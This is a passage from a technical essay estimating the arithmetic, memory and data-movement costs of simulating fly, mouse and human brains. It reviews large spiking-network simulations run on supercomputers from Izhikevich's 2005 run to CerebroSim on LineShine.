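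This gap determines whether existing hardware could do enough arithmetic. The first version of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs built by the AI company xAI, could in theory do about 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is 100 times the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. If an emulation needs 10^25 operations per second, the same cluster would run it 100,000 times slower than the brain, even with no delays in moving data. A neuromorphic chip would not solve this problem, because circuits designed to imitate simple spiking neurons don't calculate a cell's metabolism.

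### Matching a brain's abilities is a different target

People often quote Carlsmith's estimate in discussions of emulation, but he was estimating the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a human brain, not to simulate one. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to predict when advanced AI might arrive. He asked how many operations would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a human brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper. The software need not work as a brain does or preserve any particular person's memories or personality. He explicitly excluded consciousness and personal identity, insofar as they involve more than turning inputs into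 outputs.

One of Carlsmith's methods resembles an emulation estimate. It multiplies the brain's synaptic events, about 10^13 to 10^15 per second, by one to a hundred operations each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought this range plausible and argued that the brain's other forms of signalling would not raise it much. But these operations only have to preserve what each synapse contributes to the brain's abilities, while an emulation would also have to preserve the peculiarities of one person's synapses. Carlsmith also cites an earlier estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for a simulation detailed enough to capture an individual personality. Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per synaptic event to cover interactions in the dendrites, and arrived at 10^19 per second.

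Another of Carlsmith's methods shows the difference more clearly. It uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If thinking consists of operations that erase bits, this limits how many the brain can perform. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that a computer would need more than that to match the brain's abilities, though he didn't consider the argument conclusive. The limit doesn't apply to the number of operations a computer needs to model the brain's chemistry. Simulating even a glass of water atom by atom would overwhelm any computer, although the water itself computes nothing useful.

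A faithful emulation of a capable person could perform that person's tasks, so it needs at least as many operations as the most efficient program for those tasks. Carlsmith's figure is probably enough for the tasks, but the minimum could be lower. An emulation could therefore need more or fewer operations than Carlsmith's figure.

### The 2025 scenarios for fly, mouse and human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements of two particular models, without addressing what is truly necessary. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses with an alpha-function time course. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, so it includes some dendritic processing and short-term plasticity. They counted operations as Skocik and Long did and multiplied by the number of neurons and synapses in each species.

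Their online summary gives the totals below for the mouse and the human. The fly's totals are the mouse's divided by about 4,400, the ratio of mouse synapses to fly synapses.

| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | Operations per second in real time | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | About 1 to 2 × 10^12 | Under 0.5 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 2 × 10^11 | 5 to 10 × 10^15 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
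| Human | 86 billion | 10^14 or more | About 10^19 | 1 to 3 petabytes |

A simulated fly brain fits on one GPU in both scenarios, and a mouse brain needs a fairly small group of them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human brain to need a very large cluster, though no larger than those used for the largest AI systems.

The choice of neuron model makes little difference to the human total of 10^19 operations per second unless the model is far more elaborate, because most of that total comes from updating synapses. At 40 operations per millisecond each, 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons need about 3 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 0.03% of the total. Five-compartment neurons need 5 × 10^17, or about 5%. Neurons with 500 compartments each would need about 5 × 10^19, five times the present total.

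If the program updates synapses only when a spike arrives, they need only about 10^15 operations per second, assuming ten operations per event and one spike per neuron per second. The five-compartment neurons then account for most of the arithmetic, and the total falls about twentyfold, to 5 × 10^17 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a larger saving, of several orders of magnitude, even with neurons of this kind. Better software could therefore help more than several years of progress in chips.

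Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, so neither emulation could form lasting new memories. A person emulated this way might remember childhood and follow a conversation but forget it by the next day. That might be enough for a short experiment, but it is much less than most people mean by an upload. Adding a spike-timing rule would roughly double the number of synaptic events to process, which an event-driven program could handle. Nobody knows whether such a simple rule would be good enough.

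Both scenarios also omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Tracking the chemicals themselves might take little computation, because they spread slowly. Suppose the model divides the brain's 1.2 million cubic millimetres into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, and updates ten chemicals in each cube a hundred times a second, with ten operations per update. This comes to about 10^13 operations per second, a millionth of the human total. Finding out how each type of neuron responds to each chemical would be much harder.

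The third omission is glial cells, which are roughly as numerous as neurons and may do more than maintenance. If simulating each one took as many operations as a five-compartment neuron, they would add another 5 × 10^17 operations per second. These omissions would seriously undermine the estimates only if they required modeling the chemistry inside each cell or synapse. The totals also exclude the work of fitting the model to measurements before it runs, which Zanichelli and colleagues considered too variable to estimate.

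### The memory to hold it

A slow computer can run a brain simulation by taking longer, but it still needs enough storage to hold the model's state. At 8 bytes per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 8 × 10^14 bytes, or 0.8 petabytes.

A simple synapse can be stored in eight bytes, or 64 bits. Identifying the receiving neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Another 16 can hold the synapse's strength, and the remaining 11 can record the spike's travel time, up to about 200 milliseconds in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Each sending neuron has its own list of synapses, so no synapse has to record where its spikes come from.

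Simulating plasticity takes more memory. The two changing quantities in the Tsodyks-Markram model take 4 bytes each at 32-bit precision, which doubles the total to 1.6 petabytes. A calcium variable for long-term learning takes another 4 bytes, and the extra precision needed for slow learning would take 4 more. With both, each synapse takes 24 bytes and the whole brain 2.4 petabytes. The total would be higher still if each synapse also needed its own measured recovery times and learning rates.

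The neurons themselves need little memory. Five compartments with four 32-bit variables each take 80 bytes per neuron, or 7 terabytes for all the neurons in the brain. With 500 compartments each, the neurons would need about 0.7 petabytes, nearly as much as the synapses need in the simplest model.

Some existing machines have this much memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind placed next to the processors. The 100,000 GPUs of the first Colossus had 80 gigabytes each, or 8 petabytes in total. Either could hold the 2.4-petabyte model. If the human brain has 10^15 synapses, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, the simple version needs 8 petabytes and the plastic one needs 24, more than either machine has.

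Programmers can reduce the memory a simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues that ran 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each. That is 224 terabytes, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. In an earlier large simulation, Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic strengths, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. An emulation can't do this, because its synapses must match those formed over one person's life, and no formula would reproduce them.

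A sufficiently detailed model would need far more memory and arithmetic than computers can supply. The roadmap's memory estimates range from 5 × 10^15 bits, about 0.6 petabytes, to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The highest estimate is tens of thousands of times the 16 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for the world's digital storage in 2025. Large conventional machines already have roughly enough memory and processing power for models of neurons and synapses, but to run one in real time they would also have to move data between memory and processors fast enough.

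## Why moving data limits brain simulation on conventional machines

A processor core can add two numbers in about a billionth of a second, but it typically waits around 100 billionths of a second for a number from main memory. Most programs reduce the effect of this delay by doing a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, or by reading memory in a predictable order so that the data arrives in time. A brain simulation spends much of its time reading one synapse, doing one addition at an unpredictable memory address, and moving on to the next synapse.

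### One cycle of a simulation

Simulators advance a model brain in short cycles. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues divide the cycle into four phases, following the terminology of NEST, a widely used open-source simulator.

In the update phase, each core goes through its own neurons, reading each one's state and the input due at this time step, calculating the new voltage, writing the state back and recording whether the neuron fired. For a simple neuron, this takes about 10 operations per step (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*). Neurons of the same type are stored next to one another in memory, so the hardware can usually predict what data the core will need next and fetch it early.

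The cores then collect the spikes in a buffer that lists the ID number of each neuron that fired. If neurons fire once a second and a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, only one neuron in 10,000 fires in any step, so the cores write little data.

In the communication phase, the processors exchange these buffers. The messages are short, but usually no processor can continue until the exchange is finished, so they all wait for the slowest.

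In the delivery phase, for each incoming spike, a core reads the strength, delay and receiving neuron's location for every synapse on the sending neuron's list. Each neuron has a ring buffer, a circular array with one slot for each upcoming time step. The core adds the synapse's strength to the slot in the receiving neuron's buffer for the step when the spike should take effect. If the delay is 1.5 milliseconds, that slot is 15 steps ahead.

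NEST is therefore time-driven for neurons and event-driven for synapses.

### Why delivering spikes is slow

The synapses on one sender's list lie side by side in memory, so a core can read them quickly, but the neurons that receive the signals are scattered. Each receiving neuron has inputs from thousands of senders, and no memory layout can place it next to its neighbours on all of their lists. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting pattern of memory access as "practically random".

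Random access makes the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds recently used data, much less effective. Data usually moves from main memory into the cache in lines of 64 bytes. If a core uses only 8 of those bytes, moving the other 56 wastes bandwidth, and other data will probably replace the line before the core uses anything else in it.

Spreading a brain over more processors makes this worse. On one machine, a neuron's 10,000 synapses form one long list. On a machine with 100,000 cores, most cores hold none of them and the rest usually hold one, so a core has to jump to a new address for the synapse as well as for the receiving neuron. Pronold and colleagues measured the effect by enlarging a randomly wired network in step with the computer, so that each process (a separately running copy of the program) always held 125,000 neurons and a fixed number of synapses.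 With the original software, delivery took 4.5 times as long on 1,024 processes as on two.

The processor does very little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. In the best case, delivering a spike means reading an 8-byte synapse, reading a 4-byte running total and writing the total back. That is one addition for 16 bytes moved, or 0.06 operations per byte. If the core has to fetch a full cache line for the synapse and another for the total, and the second line is later written back to memory, the same addition moves 192 bytes.

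Processors are built for a much higher ratio of operations to bytes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer whose processors can each do about 60 trillion double-precision operations per second and read about 4 terabytes per second from their fast memory. A program therefore has to do about 15 operations on every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy.

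Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020), in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, calculated the number of operations per byte of data moved in whole simulations of three published brain tissue models. One model had integrate-and-fire neurons, another had point neurons and more realistic synapses, and the third had detailed dendrites. They counted the operations and bytes by hand and combined the counts with a mathematical description of an 18-core Intel processor. The detailed model needed about 37,000 times as many operations per neuron as the simplest. But all three did between 0.13 and 0.27 operations per byte, because simulating a more detailed neuron means fetching more numbers as well as solving more equations. At those ratios, a LineShine processor reading everything from its fast memory would use less than 2%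 of its arithmetic capacity.

Cremonesi and Schürmann also predicted that all three models would use over 90% of the Intel chip's memory bandwidth before all 18 cores were at work, if the data came from main memory at every step. After that point, additional cores would hardly help. They checked these predictions against benchmark runs with unconnected neurons that received random input. The predictions are better evidence of where a simulation spends its time than of exactly how long a large simulation takes.

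Matrix units, the parts of AI chips that multiply blocks of numbers, don't help much with delivering spikes. A program could deliver all the spikes of one step by multiplying a table of synaptic strengths by a list showing which neurons had fired. For a human brain, the table would have 86 billion rows and 86 billion columns, or about 7 × 10^21 entries. Nearly all of them would be zero, because each neuron connects to only a thousand or so others, and nearly all of the list would be zero too. Delivering the spikes one at a time is far better because it takes only 10^10 additions per step.

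Dividing the work among cores creates another difficulty, because two cores may deliver spikes to the same neuron at the same moment. If both read the old total, add their own contribution and write the result, one contribution is lost. Programs can prevent this by making one core wait for the other, which takes time, or by giving each core its own copy of the totals and adding the copies together, which uses more memory and moves more data. NEST avoids the problem by storing each synapse with its receiving neuron, so that only one core writes to that neuron. But then many cores have to process each spike, because its target neurons are spread across them.

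### What better software has recovered

Some of the time spent waiting for data comes from how the programs are written. Kunkel and colleagues shrank NEST's record of a synapse from 48 bytes to 16 or 24, and cut the bookkeeping for a neuron with only one target on a core from well over 100 bytes to a few dozen. They ran the same networks on the old and new versions using two supercomputers, JUQUEEN in Germany and the K computer in Japan. Both versions did the same neuron and synapse calculations, but the new one was usually faster, especially when it ran on a large part of the machine. They attributed this to better use of the cache. They didn't measure the cache directly, but it is hard to think of another reason why the same calculations would finish sooner.

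A NEST simulation on the K computer, the largest of its kind at the time, used 82,944 nodes with eight cores each to simulate 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. One second of brain time took about 41 minutes, almost 2,500 times slower than real time. This slowdown reflects the software as well as the hardware, because the software sent every spike to every core. Each neuron had 6,000 synapses, so it could have targets on at most 6,000 of the 663,552 cores. The remaining cores, more than 99% of the total, received each of its spikes and discarded it. Later versions of NEST send a spike only to processes that have a target for it.

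Pronold and colleagues tried to reduce the waits in the delivery phase. The old program read a synapse, went to its target and did the addition before reading the next synapse. One change was to read 16 synapses, tell the processor to start fetching all 16 targets, and then do the 16 additions, so that the waits overlapped. Another was to handle the incoming spikes in batches. Together with a reorganisation of the code described in their companion paper, the changes halved delivery time on two processes and cut it to about a third on 1,024.

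The whole simulation took 49% less time on 512 processes. On 1,024 processes the saving fell to 28%, because exchanging spikes then took longer than delivering them. On a newer Intel processor, telling the hardware what to fetch either had no effect or slowed small runs down. Pronold and colleagues suspected that this processor was already fetching the data in time.

Cremonesi and Schürmann were more pessimistic, and thought the unpredictable order of the synapses would make early fetching largely ineffective. But they also noticed that delivery ran much faster than they would expect if each access had to wait for the one before, because spikes are independent and a processor can have several requests under way at once. Measurements support Pronold and colleagues, but a program that takes half as long still uses only a small part of the processor's arithmetic capacity. Their results also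 come from synapses that don't learn. A learning synapse needs more information about the receiving neuron, such as the time of its last spike, so the processor has more data to fetch.

### How much traffic a human brain would create

Poor efficiency matters less if a machine has spare bandwidth. To run a human brain in real time, a time-driven program has to read all 10^14 synapses, at 8 bytes each, every 0.1 milliseconds, or 8 × 10^18 bytes per second. A LineShine processor supplies 4 terabytes per second, so this takes two million of them. If neurons fire once a second on average, an event-driven program needs only 8 × 10^14 bytes per second, which 200 processors can supply.

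Each LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing all the synapses takes 25,000 processors, far more than the 200 that would supply the bandwidth the event-driven program needs in the ideal case. A machine with 25,000 processors has 125 times that bandwidth, but the time-driven program would still run on it at least 80 times slower than real time. The ten-thousandfold saving in updates thus carries over to bandwidth, and whether this machine has enough bandwidth to simulate the brain in real time depends on which of the two programs is used.

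The ideal figure of 200 processors is based on the assumptions that every byte fetched is useful and that the neurons themselves cause no traffic. The table below gives figures without these assumptions. The simple neuron's state takes up 16 bytes and the five-compartment neuron's takes up 80, and the program reads and writes each neuron's state at every step.

| Traffic for a human brain in real time | Bytes per second | Processors needed at 4 terabytes per second |
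|---|---|---|
| All synapses, every 0.1 milliseconds | 8 × 10^18 | 2,000,000 |
| Only synapses that receive a spike, 8 bytes each | 8 × 10^14 | 200 |
| The same, with a full 64-byte line for each synapse | 6.4 × 10^15 | 1,600 |
| The same, with a line read and written for each receiving neuron | 1.9 × 10^16 | 4,800 |
| States of simple neurons, every 0.1 milliseconds | 2.8 × 10^16 | 6,900 |
| States of five-compartment neurons, every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.4 × 10^17 | 34,000 |
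| For comparison: storing the synapses in fast memory | | 25,000 |

Irregular access raises the traffic from synapses 24-fold, but about 12,000 of the machine's 25,000 processors could still carry the total traffic for a brain of simple neurons. The five-compartment neurons are a bigger problem than the synapses. With them, the same machine would take about 1.6 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

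Simulators can reduce the memory traffic from neuron state by advancing each neuron several steps at a time. If no new spike can reach a neuron for the next ten steps, a core can compute all ten before moving to the next neuron, and fetch the neuron's state from main memory once instead of ten times. Cremonesi and Schürmann report that the leading simulators already do this. The shortest delay between neurons limits how many steps a core can compute at once, so the method gives no benefit if that delay is only one step long.

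A core also has to keep several memory requests under way at once. Each of the 25,000 processors would deliver 4 billion synaptic events per second, so each of its 304 cores would have to finish one every 76 nanoseconds. An event needs two memory reads, one after the other, which keep it waiting for about 200 nanoseconds. Each core would therefore have to work on about three events at a time, fewer than the 16 that Pronold and colleagues handled in a batch.

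When each processor has more memory, fewer are needed to hold the synapses, so each must handle more traffic. About 2,800 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each could hold the synapses, but in the worst case each GPU would have to handle nearly 7 terabytes per second for the synapses alone. Synapses that learn need more memory and bandwidth. At 24 bytes each, they would fill 75,000 LineShine processors. If learning also doubled the number of events, and the program wrote each synapse back after changing it, the synapse traffic would require the bandwidth of about 13,000 of these processors.

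All these figures assume that the work is spread evenly, which it won't be, because some parts of the brain fire much more than others. But the figures support the conclusion of Zanichelli and colleagues that processing power is no longer the main hardware limit for simulating mammalian brains. The other limits they name are memory capacity and the bandwidth of the connections between processors.

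### Sending spikes between machines

A simulation that fills 25,000 processors has to send spikes between them. If every spike went to every processor, 86 billion spikes per second at 4 bytes each would bring 344 gigabytes per second to each processor, but LineShine's network connections can carry only about 100. Sending each spike only to the processors that hold one of its targets cuts the load to about 16 gigabytes per second per processor, even if the targets are scattered at random.

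However, the load consists of tiny messages. In a single step of 0.1 milliseconds, about 340 of the 3.4 million neurons on a processor fire. Each has more than a thousand targets, so together they send about 400,000 notices to 25,000 destinations, or about 16 notices and 64 bytes per destination. Feng and colleagues note that network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, while the average message in their simulation was 357 bytes. A network whose rated speed is high enough may therefore be far too slow in practice unless the program combines messages that are going the same way.

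The program can't hold spikes for long to send them together, because each spike has to arrive before its effect is due. In a brain, a spike takes between about 0.1 and more than 10 milliseconds to act on the receiving neuron. If the shortest delay between any two neurons is 1.5 milliseconds, processors can work independently for 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time before they have to exchange spikes. The network that Pronold and colleagues used had this delay, so it needed 667 exchanges per simulated second. Models of a small piece of cortex have delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds, which means 10,000 exchanges per simulated second.

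Each exchange takes some time even if there is almost nothing to send. If an empty exchange takes a time L and the shortest delay is δ, then the real-time factor F can't be lower than

F ≥ L/δ

however fast the processors are. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network. Suppose that processors exchange spikes in rounds, and that in each round every processor passes on all it has received so far to a new partner. The number of processors whose spikes it holds doubles each time, so 15 rounds are enough for 25,000 processors. At one hop per round, L is about 16 microseconds.

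In real time, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds gives the machine 100 microseconds per cycle, and the 16-microsecond exchange takes up about a sixth of that. An emulation running a thousand times slower has 100 milliseconds per cycle, so the exchange time is negligible. At ten times faster than real time, the cycle has to fit into 10 microseconds, which is too short for the exchange alone. At a hundred times faster, the cycle has to fit into one microsecond, which is too short for a message to complete even one hop.

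Adding processors doesn't help, because it shortens the calculation but not the exchange of spikes, which can even take longer. Cremonesi and Schürmann assumed that processors pass spikes around a ring, a method that a review had described as the most common for large messages. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to the number of processors, and 25,000 processors would need about 27 milliseconds per exchange. In their predictions, latency rather than network bandwidth always became the main limit on large clusters. Those predictions covered networks of up to 100 million neurons, so they don't contradict Zanichelli and colleagues, who were concerned with whole mammalian brains.

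Schöfmann and colleagues found a similar limit with chips that keep all their memory beside the processing units. Four chips ran a model of a square millimetre of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time, but eight chips reached 15.6 times at most. At the four-chip speed, each cycle takes only 4.4 microseconds.

Neuroscientists want such speeds because learning takes hours or days, and according to Schöfmann and colleagues, they hope eventually to run simulations at a hundred times real time. An emulated person would need to run this fast to do a year's thinking in a few days, but not to hold a conversation.

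The brain's structure could partly ease this limit. About half of a cortical neuron's connections are local and have short delays, while signals between distant areas usually take more than a millisecond. Pronold and colleagues suggest placing each area of cortex on one computer or a few neighbouring ones. Spikes with short delays would then travel only a short distance, and the whole machine would need to exchange spikes only about once per millisecond of brain time. With the 16-microsecond exchange, this would raise the maximum speed from about 6 times real time to about 60.

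Better networks can increase simulation speed further, but not indefinitely. Light takes about a quarter of a microsecond to cross 50 metres of optical fibre, so a machine that fills a hall has a minimum latency set by its size, whether its chips are conventional or neuromorphic.

### The memory wall

Computers have become faster at arithmetic much more quickly than they have become faster at moving data. Over the past two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of server processors has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown about 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between processors about 1.4-fold. Engineers call the widening gap between processor and memory performance the memory wall.

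At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 240-fold in ten years, memory bandwidth 10-fold and interconnect bandwidth 5-fold. A simulation would take about four years to become ten times faster if limited by arithmetic, about ten years if limited by memory bandwidth, and about fourteen if limited by interconnect bandwidth. Forecasts that apply the growth in operations per second to brain simulation are therefore likely to overestimate its speed.

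Memory bandwidth is still growing, so the memory wall slows progress but doesn't make simulations slower than they already are. Its effect also varies by model. Cremonesi and Schürmann estimated how much faster each of their three models would run on the Intel chip if all the data fitted into the innermost cache, right beside the arithmetic units. The network of integrate-and-fire neurons would run 34 times faster, the one with more realistic synapses about 7 times, and the one with detailed dendrites only 2.4 times, because its equations keep the arithmetic units busy for much longer. They acknowledged that the estimate for delivering spikes from the cache might be highly optimistic, and they ignored whether the data would fit. The order of the three results still suggests that putting memory next to the processor would help an emulation much more if simple neurons are good enough than if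 it needs neurons in full detail.

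## What conventional supercomputers have simulated

Since 2005, researchers have used conventional computers to simulate several networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Most of these simulations tested how large a network a machine could hold and how long it would take to simulate one second of activity.

### The early runs

Izhikevich ran the earliest of these simulations on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. According to his note, which Kulchenko reproduces in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10^15) synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Running it in real time would have required about 117 million of the same processors, if the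 work had divided perfectly among them.

The synapses in this network didn't learn. According to Acamedia's *Large brain simulations*, the network was a simpler version of a model Izhikevich was developing with Gerald Edelman. The detailed version, published in Izhikevich and Edelman's *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008), had only a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses.

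Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM started from the memory available. Modha (2007) calculated that a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 8 terabytes of memory could simulate a rat-sized cortex in close to real time if, among other conditions, each synapse took no more than 16 bytes. Two years later the group had Dawn, a newer Blue Gene with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, enough for 9 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes simulations that filled almost all of that memory. They had about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex, and the strength of the synapses could change through learning.

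Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* called the simulation "near real-time", but Modha himself reported that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The comparison with a cat caused a bigger argument. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, called the claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM. He objected that the neurons were single points with no dendrites or detailed ion channels. He was right that the simulation was nothing like a cat's brain, but a conventional machine had still stored and updated about 10 trillion learning synapses.

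In 2012 IBM used Sequoia, a supercomputer with about 1.6 million cores, to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, about 1,540 times slower than real time. The network had more neurons and synapses than a human brain, but it consisted of two billion copies of a small circuit that IBM was developing for a neuromorphic chip. Each copy had 256 neurons and a grid of synapses that were either on or off, so each synapse took up a single bit. IBM said that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

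The 2013 run on Japan's K computer had far fewer neurons. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation* gives 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, slightly fewer than in the run Kunkel and colleagues described a year later. The article's estimate that this was 1% of the brain's network assumes that a human brain has a quadrillion synapses. If it has 100 trillion, the simulation had about 10% as many. The simulation used about a petabyte of memory, according to DV Hardware, or nearly 100 bytes per synapse.

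| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion, fixed | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2009 | About 1 billion | 10 trillion, learning | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 100 to 1,000 |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion, on or off | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | About 1,540 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | About 2,400 |

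The K computer's software could not have scaled to a human brain without changes. Every processor kept one bit for each neuron in the whole network so that it could quickly check which incoming spikes were relevant to it. For 86 billion neurons, that takes almost 11 gigabytes per processor, not counting the memory for synapses. R&D World reports that this scheme would have needed 100 times as much memory per processor as supercomputers had at the time. Later versions of NEST removed this obstacle without changing the hardware.

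### A human-sized network on GPUs

Lu, Du and colleagues, in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. They began with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of one of the authors, which divide the brain into small blocks called voxels. They assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter, and used a scan that traces bundles of nerve fibres to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel were to connect to neurons in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random.

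The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, each with four types of receptor. The model has no delays between neurons and no learning at its synapses. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, except in the cerebellum, where each of 69 billion neurons had 100. This comes to 23.9 trillion connections, half of the 47.8 trillion synapses they report. They probably counted each connection twice, once for each of the two types of receptor it acts through. If so, the machine had about 9 bytes of memory for each connection, close to the 8 bytes that a simple stored synapse needs.

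The largest practical problem was sending spikes between GPUs. Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that puts strongly connected groups of neurons on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half compared with filling each GPU with neurons in order. They also divided the GPUs into groups. A GPU with spikes for another group sends them to a "bridge" GPU in its own group, which passes them on. This reduces the number of messages to roughly its square root.

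One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired at about 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The run time therefore less than doubled when the firing rate more than quadrupled. Extrapolating from these figures suggests that the simulation would still take about 50 seconds if the neurons hardly fired at all, so a more realistic firing rate would not bring it close to real time.

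The GPUs exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond, and at the lowest firing rate each cycle took 65 milliseconds. That is about 4,000 times longer than the 16-microsecond exchange estimated above for 25,000 LineShine processors, so the network's minimum delay was not the bottleneck. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the time to memory access and spike traffic, and every GPU also had to wait for the slowest one. Better software or a better division of the work could reduce all three delays.

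As a check, a small test network was inserted into the program and also run on an ordinary processor, and the spikes came at the same times. A harder test compared time steps of one millisecond with steps of one microsecond. The neurons' voltages differed by about 5% over one second, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. The program can also use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which would reduce the error but take more computation.

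Lu and colleagues also compared the model with the scanned author's brain activity, measured indirectly through blood oxygen. At rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitting method kept adjusting synapse strengths to follow the measured signal. Lu and colleagues also did the fitting on a smaller network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then drew the full-sized model's synapse strengths from the resulting distributions.

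In another experiment, the author rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures. The researchers inferred the input to his visual cortex from his scans and fed it into the model. The model's activity correlated with his measured activity at 0.98 in the region they had fitted, but at an average of only 0.53 across the brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated at 0.575 with his actual ratings over 30 trials. Some of this agreement was built in, because the model's input came from his brain's response to the pictures rather than from the pictures themselves.

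### Detailed neurons on Fugaku

In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced that Kuriyama and colleagues had used a supercomputer to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation had about an eighth as many neurons as a mouse's whole brain.

These neurons are far more realistic than those of Lu and colleagues. Each one branches like a real cell, and the program divides it into many compartments and calculates the ion flow and voltage in each. A video accompanying the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* illustrates this. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the model covers 86 connected regions and takes its biological details from two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections.

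The simulation ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each node simulated about 62 neurons, while each of Lu and colleagues' GPUs simulated about 6 million. At 62 neurons per node, a human brain would need 1.4 billion nodes. It could need far fewer if researchers accepted a slower simulation, which would let them put more neurons on each node. But the level of detail greatly affects the size of the machine, and needing detailed neurons would be a much greater obstacle than the number of neurons in a human brain.

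Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops for this run (a petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second). Fugaku can exceed 400 petaflops, so the simulation used less than 2% of its capacity, which is unsurprising given Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis.

### CerebroSim

More recently, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, a group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a spiking network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. CerebroSim, a program that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, reached the same number of synapses with 86 billion neurons.

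CerebroSim ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026, according to Ware (2026), in *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest*. LineShine is conventional even for a supercomputer because it uses only CPUs, according to Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*. Like Lu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues derived the number of neurons in each voxel and the likelihood of connections from MRI. Both models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses, but Feng and colleagues' model includes transmission delays.

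CerebroSim divides the brain among about 295,000 processes, each of which sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. Sending a separate message to each would be very inefficient, so the program arranges the processes in a virtual grid. The best version has three dimensions, and each process communicates directly only with those in line with it along one of the dimensions. A message can reach any process in at most three hops. If the grid were a cube, about 67 processes wide, each process would have about 200 direct partners. Spikes going the same way travel together, and each process along the route keeps those meant for it and regroups the rest.

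The delays in the model also give the program time to send the messages. On average, a spike takes effect 76 time steps after it leaves the neuron, though some take effect after only one. CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are due soonest, then uses any spare capacity to send later ones early, while the processors keep calculating. The receiving process still applies each spike at the correct step. With this method, the whole program ran 59% to 262% faster than a version using standard routines, which sent every process many spikes it didn't need.

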